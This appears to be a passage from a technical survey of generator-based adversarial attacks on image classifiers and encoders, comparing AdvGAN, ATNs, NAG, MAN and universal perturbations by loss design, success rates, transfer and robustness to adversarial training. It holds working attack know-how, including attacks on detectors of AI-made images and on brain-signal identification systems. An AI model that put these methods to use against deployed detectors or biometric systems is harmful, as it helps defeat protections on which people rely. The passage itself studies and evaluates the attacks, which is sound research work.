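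Hard clipping is the simplest way to guarantee that the perturbation stays within the limit, but a pixel beyond the limit receives no gradient, because a small change to its raw value makes no difference after clipping. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) warns that per-image attacks can get stuck in such flat regions. A generator is probably less prone to this, since its weights affect many pixels across many images, and some of those pixels will still be within the limit.

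The altered image also has to stay within the valid range of pixel values, usually 0 to 1. Clipping to this range cannot break the budget, because the original pixel was already valid and clipping only moves the altered one closer to it. The local-mixup method handles both limits with one tanh. For each pixel, it computes the lowest and highest changes allowed, $l = \max(-\epsilon, -x)$ and $u = \min(\epsilon, 1-x)$, and then sets

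$$\delta = l + (u-l)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where the attack can choose $w$ freely. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a pixel at 0.95 can move down by 0.1 but up by only 0.05. The method is for per-image attacks, but a generator could output $w$ just as easily.

Tricker, the 2026 attack on detectors of AI-made images, still uses a soft penalty instead of a fixed budget, and the size of its changes depends on the detector. Awad and colleagues measured an average root-mean-square change of 3.6 brightness levels out of 255 against one detector and 6.8 against another.

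### What the discriminator adds

Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the loss in an experiment on MNIST, keeping the L∞ budget at 0.3.

| Loss used to train the generator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fooling loss, GAN loss and hinge loss | 98.3% |
| Fooling loss and hinge loss | 91.1% |
| Fooling loss and plain L2 penalty, similar to ATN | 86.2% |

The hinge loss works better than a plain L2 penalty because it doesn't penalize perturbations within the budget, whereas the L2 penalty pulls every perturbation towards zero.

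The gain from the GAN loss is more surprising, because the loss is meant to make images look real, and an extra requirement would normally make the classifier harder to fool. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN may succeed more often because its images are closer to real ones. The discriminator may also discourage extreme changes to a few pixels, which the L∞ limit would cut off anyway, and so favour changes that the limit leaves intact. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

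The ablation also compares only one setting of each loss. The ATN-like version adds the L2 norm to the fooling loss without an adjustable weight, although such a weight made a large difference to the ATN's own success rate. With a smaller penalty, the 86.2% might well have been higher. The ablation shows that the discriminator helped in this set-up, but a fair comparison would tune the weights separately for each loss and repeat the training several times.

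The main evidence that AdvGAN's images look realistic is a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Fifty workers saw pairs of images, each with an original and its adversarial version. Each pair appeared for two seconds, and workers then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. Across 500 choices on 100 pairs, they picked the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

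This is good evidence that people could not easily spot the changes, but poor evidence that the discriminator was responsible. The perturbation limit was 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. That is only slightly more than the 0.007 in the panda example, where FGSM used no discriminator. The study did not test images from a generator trained without a discriminator, which might have looked just as real at this limit. With 500 choices, the usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so a slight preference for the originals would have been hard to detect.

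A discriminator can help more when the changes are large enough to see. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) trains a generator to alter photographs so that face-swapping software produces bad results. The perturbation amplitude is 0.05, five times the limit in the human study. Sample images looked much better with the discriminator than without it, and the final design kept it. This is more direct evidence than the AdvGAN study that a discriminator improves appearance, although it rests on a visual comparison of samples.

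*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) keeps the discriminator but changes the generator's input. The generator takes random noise and the target model's features for the clean image, from its last convolutional layer, and outputs the whole altered image. Mangla and colleagues argue that these features are a better starting point than raw pixels because they are more vulnerable to small changes.

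On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN++ raised the success rate from 94.7% to 97.2% against ResNet-32 and from 99.3% to 99.92% against Wide ResNet-34. On MNIST, the gain against a classifier called model C was only 0.1 percentage points, from the 98.3% reported by Xiao and colleagues to the 98.4% reported by Mangla and colleagues. Mangla and colleagues give the earlier figure as 97.9%, which is the result Xiao and colleagues reported for model A.

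The comparison has other problems. AdvGAN++ makes untargeted attacks, which are easier than the targeted ones Xiao and colleagues concentrated on. It uses a plain L2 penalty, and Mangla and colleagues state no perturbation budget for their results. It also requires the attacker to run part of the target model on every new image, which gives up the main advantage of a semi-white-box attack. Both methods use a discriminator, so comparing them doesn't show whether one is necessary.

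A generator does not need a discriminator to reach a high success rate. The universal generator of Poursaeed and colleagues did better without one, and the 2019 embedding attack and *GENADA* both train on a classification term alone. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) drops both the discriminator and the input image. Its generator turns random numbers into perturbations and learns to make the classifier's internal features for altered images as different as possible from those for clean ones. Baytaş and Deb use it to train more robust classifiers, so it matters little whether the images look natural to a person.

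Good image quality doesn't always require a discriminator either. Awad and colleagues measured Tricker's images with LPIPS, which compares two pictures using a neural network's internal features and gives 0 for identical ones. Tricker averaged 0.04 across four detectors, compared with 0.15 and 0.19 for two per-image attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255, though at least one of the per-image attacks did better on two of the four detectors. The shortcuts in Tricker's U-Net may provide much of the image quality that AdvGAN uses a discriminator to achieve.

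A discriminator may still be useful where distance is a poor measure of how normal an input looks. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) attacks systems that identify people from brain activity recorded with electrodes on the scalp. It trains a generator against a frozen surrogate model, using a discriminator that compares genuine and altered recordings and a soft penalty on the size of the change. Except for the surrogate, this is close to the 2018 AdvGAN method. A learned test is appealing here because few people could judge by eye whether such a recording is natural.

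### Success against undefended models

AdvGAN fooled all five of the small-image classifiers in its main semi-white-box test on most attempts.

| Data | Target model | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Model A | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| MNIST | Model B | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| MNIST | Model C | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% |

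The CIFAR-10 classifier that was more accurate on clean images was also easier to fool. The attack succeeded less often when Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on a distilled copy of the target model instead of the model itself.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 images from a 2017 competition. AdvGAN succeeded on all 100 with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Each image had a random wrong class as its target. This makes the result impressive but hard to interpret, because 100 random draws from 999 wrong classes would give about 95 different targets, and the AdvGAN loss trains a generator for only one. They do not explain whether they trained a separate generator for each class or changed the design, nor which images they used for training.

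Karantonis (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN*, tried to reproduce the result and fell well short: Inception v3 still classified 70% of the altered images correctly, down from about 95% on clean ones. Karantonis guessed that the original generator had trained on additional ImageNet data, or that the original target model had trained only on the competition images. This was one person's project, so the gap could also come from the settings used in the reimplementation. Still, the 100% figure is weaker evidence than the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, which cover more models and have a clearer set-up.

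### Success against adversarially trained models

Adversarial training reduced AdvGAN's success rate to between 5.6% and 29.5%. Xiao and colleagues tested three versions of this defence on each of the five architectures. The first trains the classifier on FGSM examples made against itself. Ensemble training adds FGSM examples made against two other architectures, and iterative training uses the stronger multi-step examples of Mądry and colleagues.

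In the table, the number in brackets is the better of two per-image attacks, FGSM and an optimisation-based attack like Carlini and Wagner's.

| Target model | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 8.0% (4.6%) | 6.3% (4.2%) | 5.6% (4.4%) |
| MNIST, model B | 7.2% (6.0%) | 5.8% (3.2%) | 6.6% (9.0%) |
| MNIST, model C | 18.7% (3.0%) | 13.5% (2.2%) | 12.6% (1.9%) |
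| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 16.0% (13.1%) | 14.3% (10.3%) | 29.5% (22.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 14.3% (7.6%) | 13.9% (8.4%) | 20.8% (14.9%) |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was model B with iterative training, where FGSM reached 9.0%.

All three attacks used gradients from the undefended model. The attacker did not know about the defence and sent the finished images to a defended model with the same architecture. The results therefore measure how well perturbations transfer from one set of weights to another. An attacker with access to the defended model could train the generator against it directly and might do better.

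On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded most often against iterative training, which is odd because Mądry and colleagues designed it to withstand stronger attacks than FGSM. Part of the reason may be that the defended models misclassify some images even without an attack. Training on strong adversarial examples can badly reduce accuracy on clean images, as Baytaş and Deb note. The success rates may include these errors, which we can't subtract because Xiao and colleagues don't report the defended models' accuracy on clean images.

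Mangla and colleagues repeated this test with AdvGAN++ and reported success rates from 20.0% to 43.2%. In their table, AdvGAN's results for ensemble training are accidentally swapped with those for iterative training. With the columns matched correctly, AdvGAN++ still has a higher success rate in all nine comparisons, but the gap for ResNet-32 with iterative training falls from 18 percentage points to 3. The missing perturbation budget also matters here, because larger perturbations would raise the success rate against any of these defences.

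### The MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from the *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest run by Mądry and colleagues. They trained a robust digit classifier and published its architecture and training code, but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The organisers ranked the attacks by the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, lowest first.

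AdvGAN took first place, leaving the defended model with 92.76% accuracy on the altered images. The paper's abstract gives this figure as "92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread as the attack's success rate. The model misclassified only 7.24% of the images, including any it would have misclassified anyway. The runner-up, which ran PGD against three separately trained copies of the network, left the model with 93.54% accuracy, a difference of 78 images out of 10,000.

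The 88.93% that Xiao and colleagues report for white-box access is also remaining accuracy, but for a different robust network, whose weights the organisers had made public. Although the generator could train directly against this defended model, almost nine in ten attacks failed. In the same comparison, the best results for the other attacks were remaining accuracies of 95.23% for FGSM, 93.66% for PGD and 91.69% for the optimisation-based attack.

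AdvGAN's lead over PGD may be partly due to how much computation PGD used. When the organisers later tested 100-step PGD on the formerly secret network, a single run reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%. Running PGD from 50 random starting points and keeping the strongest attack for each image reduced it to 89.62%.

The black-box contest closed on October 15, 2017, with AdvGAN still in first place. The organisers then released the secret weights and opened a white-box leaderboard, which accepted entries until May 2022 and does not include AdvGAN. The best entry, a per-image method called Guided Local Attack from August 2021, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.00%, only 1.62 percentage points lower than the restarted PGD of 2017. Eleven other submissions also reduced accuracy below AdvGAN's figure of 88.93%, but AdvGAN was measured on the public network, so ranking it directly against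 them would be unfair.

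## Why a generator trained on one classifier fails on another

AdvGAN and the ATN penalise perturbations differently, but both learn how to fool a classifier from the same source, that classifier's gradient. Call this gradient $g_k$ at training step $k$. The other factor in each update, $\partial G/\partial\theta$, contains nothing about $f$, and neither do the penalties on size and appearance. Everything $G$ learns about the target model therefore arrives through $g_k$. Leaving out the penalties, and with plain gradient descent at a learning rate $\eta$, the weights after $K$ steps equal their random starting values minus a long sum:

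$$\theta_K = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_k$$

A generator trained against one model, $f$, encodes which pixel changes moved $f$ towards the wrong answer on average over the training images.

Suppose the attacker now uses the generator against a second classifier $h$, whose gradient at the image is $g_h$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss of $h$ changes by about $g_h \cdot \delta$. If $G$ has learned to output $\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_f)$, the best small step against $f$, the change is

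$$g_h \cdot \delta = -\epsilon\,(A - B)$$

where $A$ adds up the sizes of the entries of $g_h$ that have the same sign in both gradients, and $B$ adds up the rest. Against $f$ itself, $B$ is zero. If the signs in the two gradients are unrelated, $A$ and $B$ are about equal, and the perturbation does no more to $h$ than random noise would. How well a generator transfers depends on how far $A$ exceeds $B$.

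### What training fixes

The target model is one of four things that training fixes. The others are the target class, the training data and the perturbation budget.

The target class $t$ is part of the loss, so a different class would have produced different gradients from the first step. A generator trained to make a classifier output "golf ball" may still cause errors, but not the ones needed by an attacker who wants "broccoli". The target class is sometimes visible in the perturbation itself. Hayes and Danezis trained universal perturbations for three ImageNet classes, and the one for golf balls had a clear golf-ball texture. Some later generators take the class as an input, so they are not restricted to one target, but they are harder to train.

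Both the amount and the kind of training data affect how often a generator fools classifiers. The generator in *NAG*, which produces universal perturbations, fooled the ImageNet classifier ResNet-152 on 61.5% of test images after training on 1,000 pictures, 87.2% after 10,000 and 91.2% after 50,000. Its average fooling rate on three other classifiers also rose, from 39.5% to 67.5%.

For the kind of data, the clearest measurements come from attacks on encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and leaves the classifying to a small extra network called a head. Companies publish encoders trained on large collections of images, and users add heads for their own tasks. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, train a generator to give every image the same features as one picture chosen by the attacker. Any head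 should then give all of them that picture's label. The loss is

$$2\,\big\|E(x + G(x)) - E(x_t)\big\|_2 + \big\|G(x)\big\|_2$$

where $E$ is the frozen encoder and $x_t$ the chosen picture.

The attack targeted ten encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10. On ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs, a generator trained on CIFAR-10 images produced the chosen label 60.8% of the time on average, ranging from 21% to 98% across encoders. A generator trained on ANIMALS10 averaged 97.7%. The ANIMALS10 generators lost almost nothing in the other direction, averaging 99.4% on CIFAR-10. More varied training pictures may explain the asymmetry, though three datasets are too few to establish that.

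Of the four changes, a change in the perturbation budget is the mildest. On a linear classifier, the attacker could simply rescale the perturbation, because the best direction is the same at every size. Real networks are nonlinear, so a direction that works at 13 brightness levels may be a poor choice at 7. Even without this problem, a smaller budget lowers the fooling rate considerably. For image-dependent perturbations against VGG-16, Poursaeed and colleagues report fooling rates of 88.5% at a limit of 13, 80.8% at 10 and 66.9% at 7.

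### Two linear classifiers

A change of model does the most damage, and four numbers are enough to show how. Take two classifiers that each compute a weighted sum and predict one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative:

$$w = (2, -1, 1, -2), \qquad v = (2, 1, -1, -2)$$

The input is $x = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, whose values can range from −1 to 1, and both classifiers give it a score of 2. The classifiers have the same signs on the first and last weights but opposite signs on the two middle weights.

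With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the strongest attack on $w$ is $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = (-0.6, 0.6, -0.6, 0.6)$. The table compares it with a perturbation that changes only the first and last coordinates.

| Perturbation | Score of $w$ | Score of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| (−0.6, 0.6, −0.6, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.6) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first attack fools $w$ by a wide margin but fails on $v$. Its two middle changes lower the score of $w$ by 1.2 and raise the score of $v$ by the same amount. Without those two changes, the attack loses most of its margin on $w$ but fools both classifiers.

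Training against several models finds the second perturbation without anyone specifying which coordinates to avoid. If the loss is the sum of the two scores, its gradient is $w + v = (4, 0, 0, -4)$. The middle entries cancel, so training changes the perturbation only in the coordinates where the models agree.

This also helps against models not used in training. Suppose an unseen classifier has the same first and last weights, and each middle weight is either 1 or −1. The attack made for $w$ changes the scores of the four possible classifiers to −1.6, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.8, while the shared attack changes all four to −0.4. Both attacks average −0.4, so changing the middle inputs gains nothing on average, and it makes the attack fail on the classifier that scores 0.8.

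The shared attack needs a budget $\epsilon$ above one half to fool both models, whereas the attack made for $w$ needs only more than one third to fool $w$. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker could fool either model separately, but no single perturbation for this input would fool both.

### ATNs on other classifiers

Baluja and Fischer ran the corresponding test on MNIST, using five classifiers trained on the same images. They trained ATNs against one classifier, labeled "primary" in the table, and tried the altered digits on the other four, which had 98.5% to 99.1% accuracy. They then trained new ATNs against three of the five classifiers at once. An asterisk in the table marks each classifier used to train the ATN.

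| Classifier | Trained on primary, $\beta = 0.005$ | Trained on three, $\beta = 0.010$ | Trained on three, $\beta = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: two convolutional layers | 82.5%* | 89.9%* | 93.6%* |
| Same architecture, new initial weights | 15.7% | 37.9% | 34.7% |
| Three layers with 4×4 filters | 16.1% | 83.9%* | 88.1%* |
| Three layers with 3×3 filters | 7.7% | 78.7%* | 82.7%* |
| One convolutional layer | 28.9% | 70.2% | 64.1% |

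The second row is the most informative because that classifier has the same layers and training data as the primary and differs only in its random starting weights. Success still fell from 82.5% to 15.7%. The generator had learned to fool the primary's particular weights, so knowing the target's architecture was of no use to the attacker.

These are targeted attacks, so the share of digits that got any wrong label was probably higher. The reranking goal may also have hurt transfer, because it keeps the original digit a close second. A perturbation that barely crosses one model's decision boundary has little margin for a model whose boundary lies elsewhere.

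Training on three classifiers more than doubled the success rate on both unseen ones, as the linear example would suggest. It also raised the success rate on the primary classifier. At $\beta = 0.010$, ATNs trained on the primary alone had reached 62% to 69%, depending on the architecture, compared with 89.9% after training on all three. Fooling three models should be harder than fooling one, so something else must have changed, probably the balance of the loss. If Baluja and Fischer added the three fooling losses without dividing by three, the closeness penalty had about a third of its former relative weight, and the ATNs could make larger changes.

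Part of the gain in transfer may come from those larger changes. Against this, halving $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.005 should also have allowed larger changes, and success on the two unseen classifiers fell slightly. A test at a fixed perturbation size would settle the matter. (The comparison may also mix two architectures of $G$. Baluja and Fischer attribute the 82.5% to their second architecture, but it matches their earlier result for the third. The gap between those two is about five points, far too small to affect the conclusion.)

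### Generators that output universal perturbations

The ATN results suggest that a generator trained against one classifier is nearly useless against any other. Universal perturbations transfer much better, and three groups built generators for them within a few months of each other. None of the three generators takes the image being attacked as input.

Hayes and Danezis feed the generator 100 random numbers. They scale its output to a tenth of the allowed size at first and increase the scale whenever training stalls. For an image that the classifier labels $c$, the loss is

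$$\log p_c(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq c} \log p_i(x+\delta) + 4\,\|\delta\|_p$$

The first two terms fall as another class overtakes $c$, and they stop affecting training once it has. Perturbations limited to 10 brightness levels raised the error rate on ImageNet images to 84.6% for VGG-19, 88.1% for ResNet-152 and 77.1% for Inception v3.

Poursaeed and colleagues start from a random picture the same size as the image and keep it fixed throughout training, so each generator produces one perturbation. Their perturbations changed the labels of 83.7% of images on VGG-16 at the same limit.

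*NAG* aims for a whole family of perturbations for each classifier. Its generator, which starts from random numbers, trains with two losses. The fooling loss is

$$L_f = -\log\left(1 - q'_c\right)$$

where $q'_c$ is the probability that the classifier still gives to the original label $c$ after the perturbation. It is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.1 when it is 0.1.

With this loss alone, the generator could ignore its random input and always output the same successful pattern. The diversity loss works against that. In each batch, every image $x_n$ gets its own perturbation $\delta_n$. The method then shuffles the perturbations, so that the same image also gets a different one, $\delta_{n'}$, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions:

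$$L_d = -\sum_{n} d\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\ f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. Training lowers $L_d$ by pushing the outputs apart, so a generator that produces only one pattern would not reduce this term.

The loss made the predicted labels more varied. For one classifier, 257 classes accounted for 95% of the labels given to perturbed images, compared with 173 for an earlier method that builds universal perturbations image by image. *NAG* also moved in ten steps from one random generator input to another. The perturbation changed gradually, and every intermediate one fooled ResNet-152 on 87% to 88% of images.

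Researchers trained the same generator design separately against each of seven ImageNet classifiers. The table shows each generator's fooling rate on the classifier it was trained against, and its lowest and highest rates on the other six.

| Trained on | Same classifier | Worst on another | Best on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 47.7% (ResNet-152) | 81.3% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 48.6% (ResNet-152) | 79.3% (VGG-F) |
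| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 56.4% (VGG-16) | 70.5% (CaffeNet) |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 54.4% (ResNet-152) | 73.3% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 65.4% (ResNet-152) | 80.6% (VGG-16) |
| ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 47.1% (VGG-F) | 66.4% (ResNet-152) |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 52.2% (VGG-16) | 73.3% (ResNet-50) |

Even the worst of these is far above the ATN's 7.7% to 28.9%. Several differences could contribute. These attacks are untargeted, which makes them easier. The perturbation may use the full budget on every image, with no closeness penalty to shrink it. And a pattern that has to work on most images can't rely on the details of any one image, which may favour weaknesses that other models share.

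Perturbations transfer better between similar models. In six of the seven rows, the best transfer result is on a model with a similar design. The similar pairs are the two VGG networks, the two ResNets, and VGG-F and CaffeNet, which are both small early designs. The VGG-19 generator did slightly better on VGG-16 than VGG-16's own generator, although the difference is within the variation between samples.

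Hayes and Danezis saw a smaller spread on CIFAR-10. A generator trained on VGG-19 caused an error rate of 66.6% on VGG-19 and 61.2% on ResNet-101, which they describe as a drop of only 5.4 points. This understates the loss, because ResNet-101 was the easier model to fool. A generator trained directly on ResNet-101 caused an error rate of 85.1%, about 24 points higher than the one trained on VGG-19.

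Joint training also helps universal generators, and it helps more when the models differ more. *NAG* trained one generator on four classifiers and tested it on three others, where it averaged 76.4%. Generators trained on just one of the four averaged between 60.2% and 71.3%. Poursaeed and colleagues trained on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together and reached 54.1% on ResNet-152, hardly more than the 52.2% from VGG-16 alone. The two VGG networks are so alike that adding the second does little to keep the generator from fitting the peculiarities of the first.

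A generator trained on a joint loss can also do poorly against a difficult model. Hayes and Danezis trained a generator on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once by adding up the three losses. On two of the classifiers, the error rate stayed within a percentage point of what separate generators achieved. On VGG-19, it dropped from 66.6% to 49.9%, below the 54.3% from a generator that had never used VGG-19. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest giving harder models more weight in such a sum.

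### One pattern for every image

Generators that take the image as input often still produce nearly the same pattern for every image. In the extreme case of a linear classifier, the gradient is $w$ for every input, so $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is the best perturbation for all images. A deep network's gradient varies, but part of it can be common to many images. Each training step adds up gradients over a batch, so the common part accumulates while the rest partly cancels, much as the middle coordinates did in $w + v$. The generator can learn the common part by producing a constant, but to learn the rest it has to predict the gradient from each image.

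One ATN put a piece of a soccer ball into the same corner of every photograph. Baluja and Fischer suggest that its loss encouraged this because a pattern at the edge of the picture disturbs the ranking of the other classes less. Poursaeed and colleagues likewise report that their untargeted generators settled on simple patterns that changed the label of most images, though the patterns kept some visible features of the input.

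Their results show how much the image was worth. All the figures below are fooling rates at a limit of 10 brightness levels.

| Target model | Universal perturbation | Image-dependent perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

The generator that produced a separate perturbation for each image did slightly worse than a fixed pattern on VGG-16 but much better on Inception v3. The gap on Inception v3 was even larger for targeted attacks, where the average success rate over ten classes was 52.0% for universal perturbations and 89.1% for image-dependent ones. A single pattern can push most images out of their class, but it is less effective at pushing them all into a particular one.

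Lei and colleagues found a larger gap when they replaced their generator with a single perturbation for all images, optimised directly. Average success over seven encoders fell from almost 100% to 76% on one dataset, 35% on another and 9% on a third. They conclude that targeted attacks need a separate perturbation for each image. That is probably right, but the experiment exaggerates the effect. The 9% was on the dataset that supplied the training images, where a fixed pattern should have done best, so the direct optimisation may have worked poorly. A universal generator trained with the same loss would have been a fairer comparison.

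Generators that attack a classifier's internal features can fail for a different reason. These methods train $G$ to move the altered image's features at one middle layer as far as possible from the clean image's. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined one such generator, LTP, which attacks a 512-channel layer of VGG-16. A channel is a grid of values that responds to one type of pattern in the image. LTP produced nearly the same perturbation for every image. It changed one channel drastically and a handful moderately, and left about 424 of the 512, or 83%, largely untouched.

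For each of the eight most disturbed channels, Nakka and Alahi then computed an artificial image that strongly activates that channel. All eight images and the generator's perturbations had similar circular textures, so the generator was using the same visual concept in all its perturbations.

The loss makes this likely. LTP maximises a squared distance, so moving one channel by 10 adds 100, while moving ten channels by 1 each adds only 10. The gradient with respect to each channel is also proportional to how far that channel has already moved, so a channel that moves further than the others early on gets the largest gradient at the next step.

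The attack therefore transfers only if the other model uses the same concept in a similar way, so that one pattern fools both. If it doesn't, the generator produces no alternative pattern, because it perturbs every image in the same way. To address this, Nakka and Alahi train separate generators for single channels.

### When the target model changes

The owner of a target model may update it after an attacker has trained a generator against it, but a small update shouldn't affect the attack much. In the linear example, the attack on $w$ left a score of −1.6 at the input $(0.4, 0.6, -0.6, 0.6)$. Bringing that score back to zero would require every weight to move by about 0.73 in the direction worst for the attacker, which is unlikely in an update made for other reasons.

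Fine-tuning, in which a user continues training an existing network on new data, is usually an update of this kind. Lei and colleagues trained their generators on public encoders, then fine-tuned each encoder together with a new head on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then attacked the fine-tuned networks with the original generators. The table gives the success rates before and after fine-tuning for generators trained on CIFAR-10 images.

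| Method used to train the encoder | Encoder frozen | Encoder fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100.0% | 99.96% |
| SimCLR | 100.0% | 99.95% |
| SwAV | 100.0% | 99.93% |
| VIbCReg | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NNCLR | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| ReSSL | 98.9% | 70.7% |

Five of the six generators lost almost no attack success when the encoders were fine-tuned. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' weights, which had nearly converged before fine-tuning and then changed very little. ReSSL, the exception, would be a good test of that explanation, because its weights should have changed more than the others'. Training the generator on different images, from ANIMALS10, raised success against the fine-tuned ReSSL encoder to 97.1%.

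The same experiments also tested generators on encoders whose weights were not related by fine-tuning. All the encoders in the table are ResNet-18s trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, but by different methods. When a generator trained on one encoder was used on another, success rates ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%. The SwAV generator, which had remained almost perfectly effective after its encoder was fine-tuned, had the lowest rate, 3.6% on VIbCReg. It reached 93.3% on SimCLR, so it had learned something that some of the other encoders shared. An attacker without access to the other encoders could hardly have predicted which ones the generator would work on.

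*Renofeation* (2020) reports that an attack built on a public pre-trained model also fools versions that users have fine-tuned end to end, and conjectures that models trained from random weights resist it because they resemble the original less. However, training from a new random start doesn't always protect a model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), attacks computed separately for each input transferred to a model trained with a different seed.

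Transfer also depends on which part of the model the generator was trained to attack. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, attacked encoders trained on ImageNet after replacing their heads with new ones for STL10. Their universal generator, AdvEncoder, trains on the encoder's features and changed the outcome on 53% to 62% of images. *NAG*, which trains on class probabilities, was trained against the encoder with its old ImageNet head and reached only 7% to 26%. The change of head can't fully explain this gap, because an older universal method that also used the old head reached 42% to 49%. AdvEncoder also remained effective after one of the encoders was fully fine-tuned.

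In a later study, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to stop such attacks during fine-tuning. They attribute the attacks' success to the stability of the encoder's weights, which gives the attacker something close to white-box access. Removing weights from the encoder hardly helped until at least 60% were gone, by which point accuracy on clean images had fallen by almost 30%. Training a new encoder to imitate the old one left an average attack success rate above 50%, so new weights can inherit the old encoder's weaknesses when they are trained on its outputs.

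Fine-tuning the encoder itself on adversarial examples, followed by ordinary fine-tuning of the layers that contributed least to robustness, did help. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against AdvEncoder then averaged 65% to 87%, depending on the encoder.

Adversarial training changes a model in the directions that a generator exploits, so a small amount of it can make an existing generator less effective than a large ordinary update would. Training the generator for longer doesn't compensate. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that further training improved transfer to an ordinary classifier but reduced transfer to an adversarially trained one.

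Hayes and Danezis trained a universal generator against a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10, retrained the classifier on the resulting examples, trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, and repeated this for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier correctly classified nearly all of the previous generator's images, but a new generator could fool it again. Attack success was 25% lower in the last round than in the first, and by then neither the generator nor the classifier was improving.

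Retraining the classifier defeated every existing generator but removed only some of the weaknesses that a new generator could find. The attacker needs access to the new weights after each retraining, but training a generator can take much less time than training the classifier. Baluja and Fischer trained their ATNs in hours, whereas the Inception ResNet v2 classifier they attacked took weeks to train.

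## Generators that take the target class as an input

For a targeted attack, a change of target class is the simplest of these mismatches to remove. The first targeted generators needed one network per class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) calculated that, at 120,000 training steps per class, covering ImageNet would take 120 million steps and produce 1,000 networks of 7.84 million weights each. Their Multi-target Adversarial Network (MAN) takes the target class as a second input, so a single network of 8.55 million weights covers all 1,000 classes after 280,000 steps.

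With 32 images per step, MAN trains on about 9,000 images for each class, whereas a single-class generator trains on 3.84 million. MAN can only work with so few images per class if most of what it learns is useful for many classes.

### How the label enters the network

A generator that takes the class $t$ as an input is called class-conditional. Its objective differs from that of a single-class generator only in that $t$ varies during training:

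$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L\big(f(x + G_\theta(x,t)),\ t\big)\right]$$

A training step in MAN, which outputs the whole altered image, runs as follows:

1. The attacker takes a batch of images and gives each one a random target class.
2. An encoder turns each image into $C$ feature maps, which are small grids of values.
3. The label becomes a one-hot vector of $K$ numbers (one per class), with the 1 in position $t$.
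4. The network merges this vector with the feature maps.
5. A decoder turns the result into the altered image $x'$.
6. The frozen target model classifies $x'$. The loss is the cross-entropy for class $t$ plus a weighted L2 distance between $x'$ and $x$.

Han and colleagues tried two ways of merging the label. The first copies the one-hot vector to every position of the grid, which gives $K$ extra maps, and a convolution then reduces all $K + C$ maps to $C$. Since each label map is constant, the convolution in effect adds a fixed number to each feature map (except near the edges of the picture). The second passes the one-hot vector through a small network that outputs $C$ values between 0 and 1, and multiplies each feature map by its value. Writing $M_j$ for map $j$ and $W$ for the convolution's weights on the image features, the two versions are

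$$M'_j = (W * M)_j + b_{j,t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M'_j = s_{j,t}\, M_j$$

So the label enters as one number per feature map, $b_{j,t}$ or $s_{j,t}$, and the decoder does the rest.

Both versions worked almost equally well with white-box access. With target classes chosen at random from all 1,000 in ImageNet, the better version succeeded on 99.2% of attempts against VGG-16 and 98.2% against ResNet-152. The perturbations had a root-mean-square change of 10 brightness levels, which is a looser limit than capping every pixel's change at 10 levels. In the same paper, single-class generators based on Poursaeed and colleagues' design reached 99.9% and 99.7%, but with a different choice of target classes.

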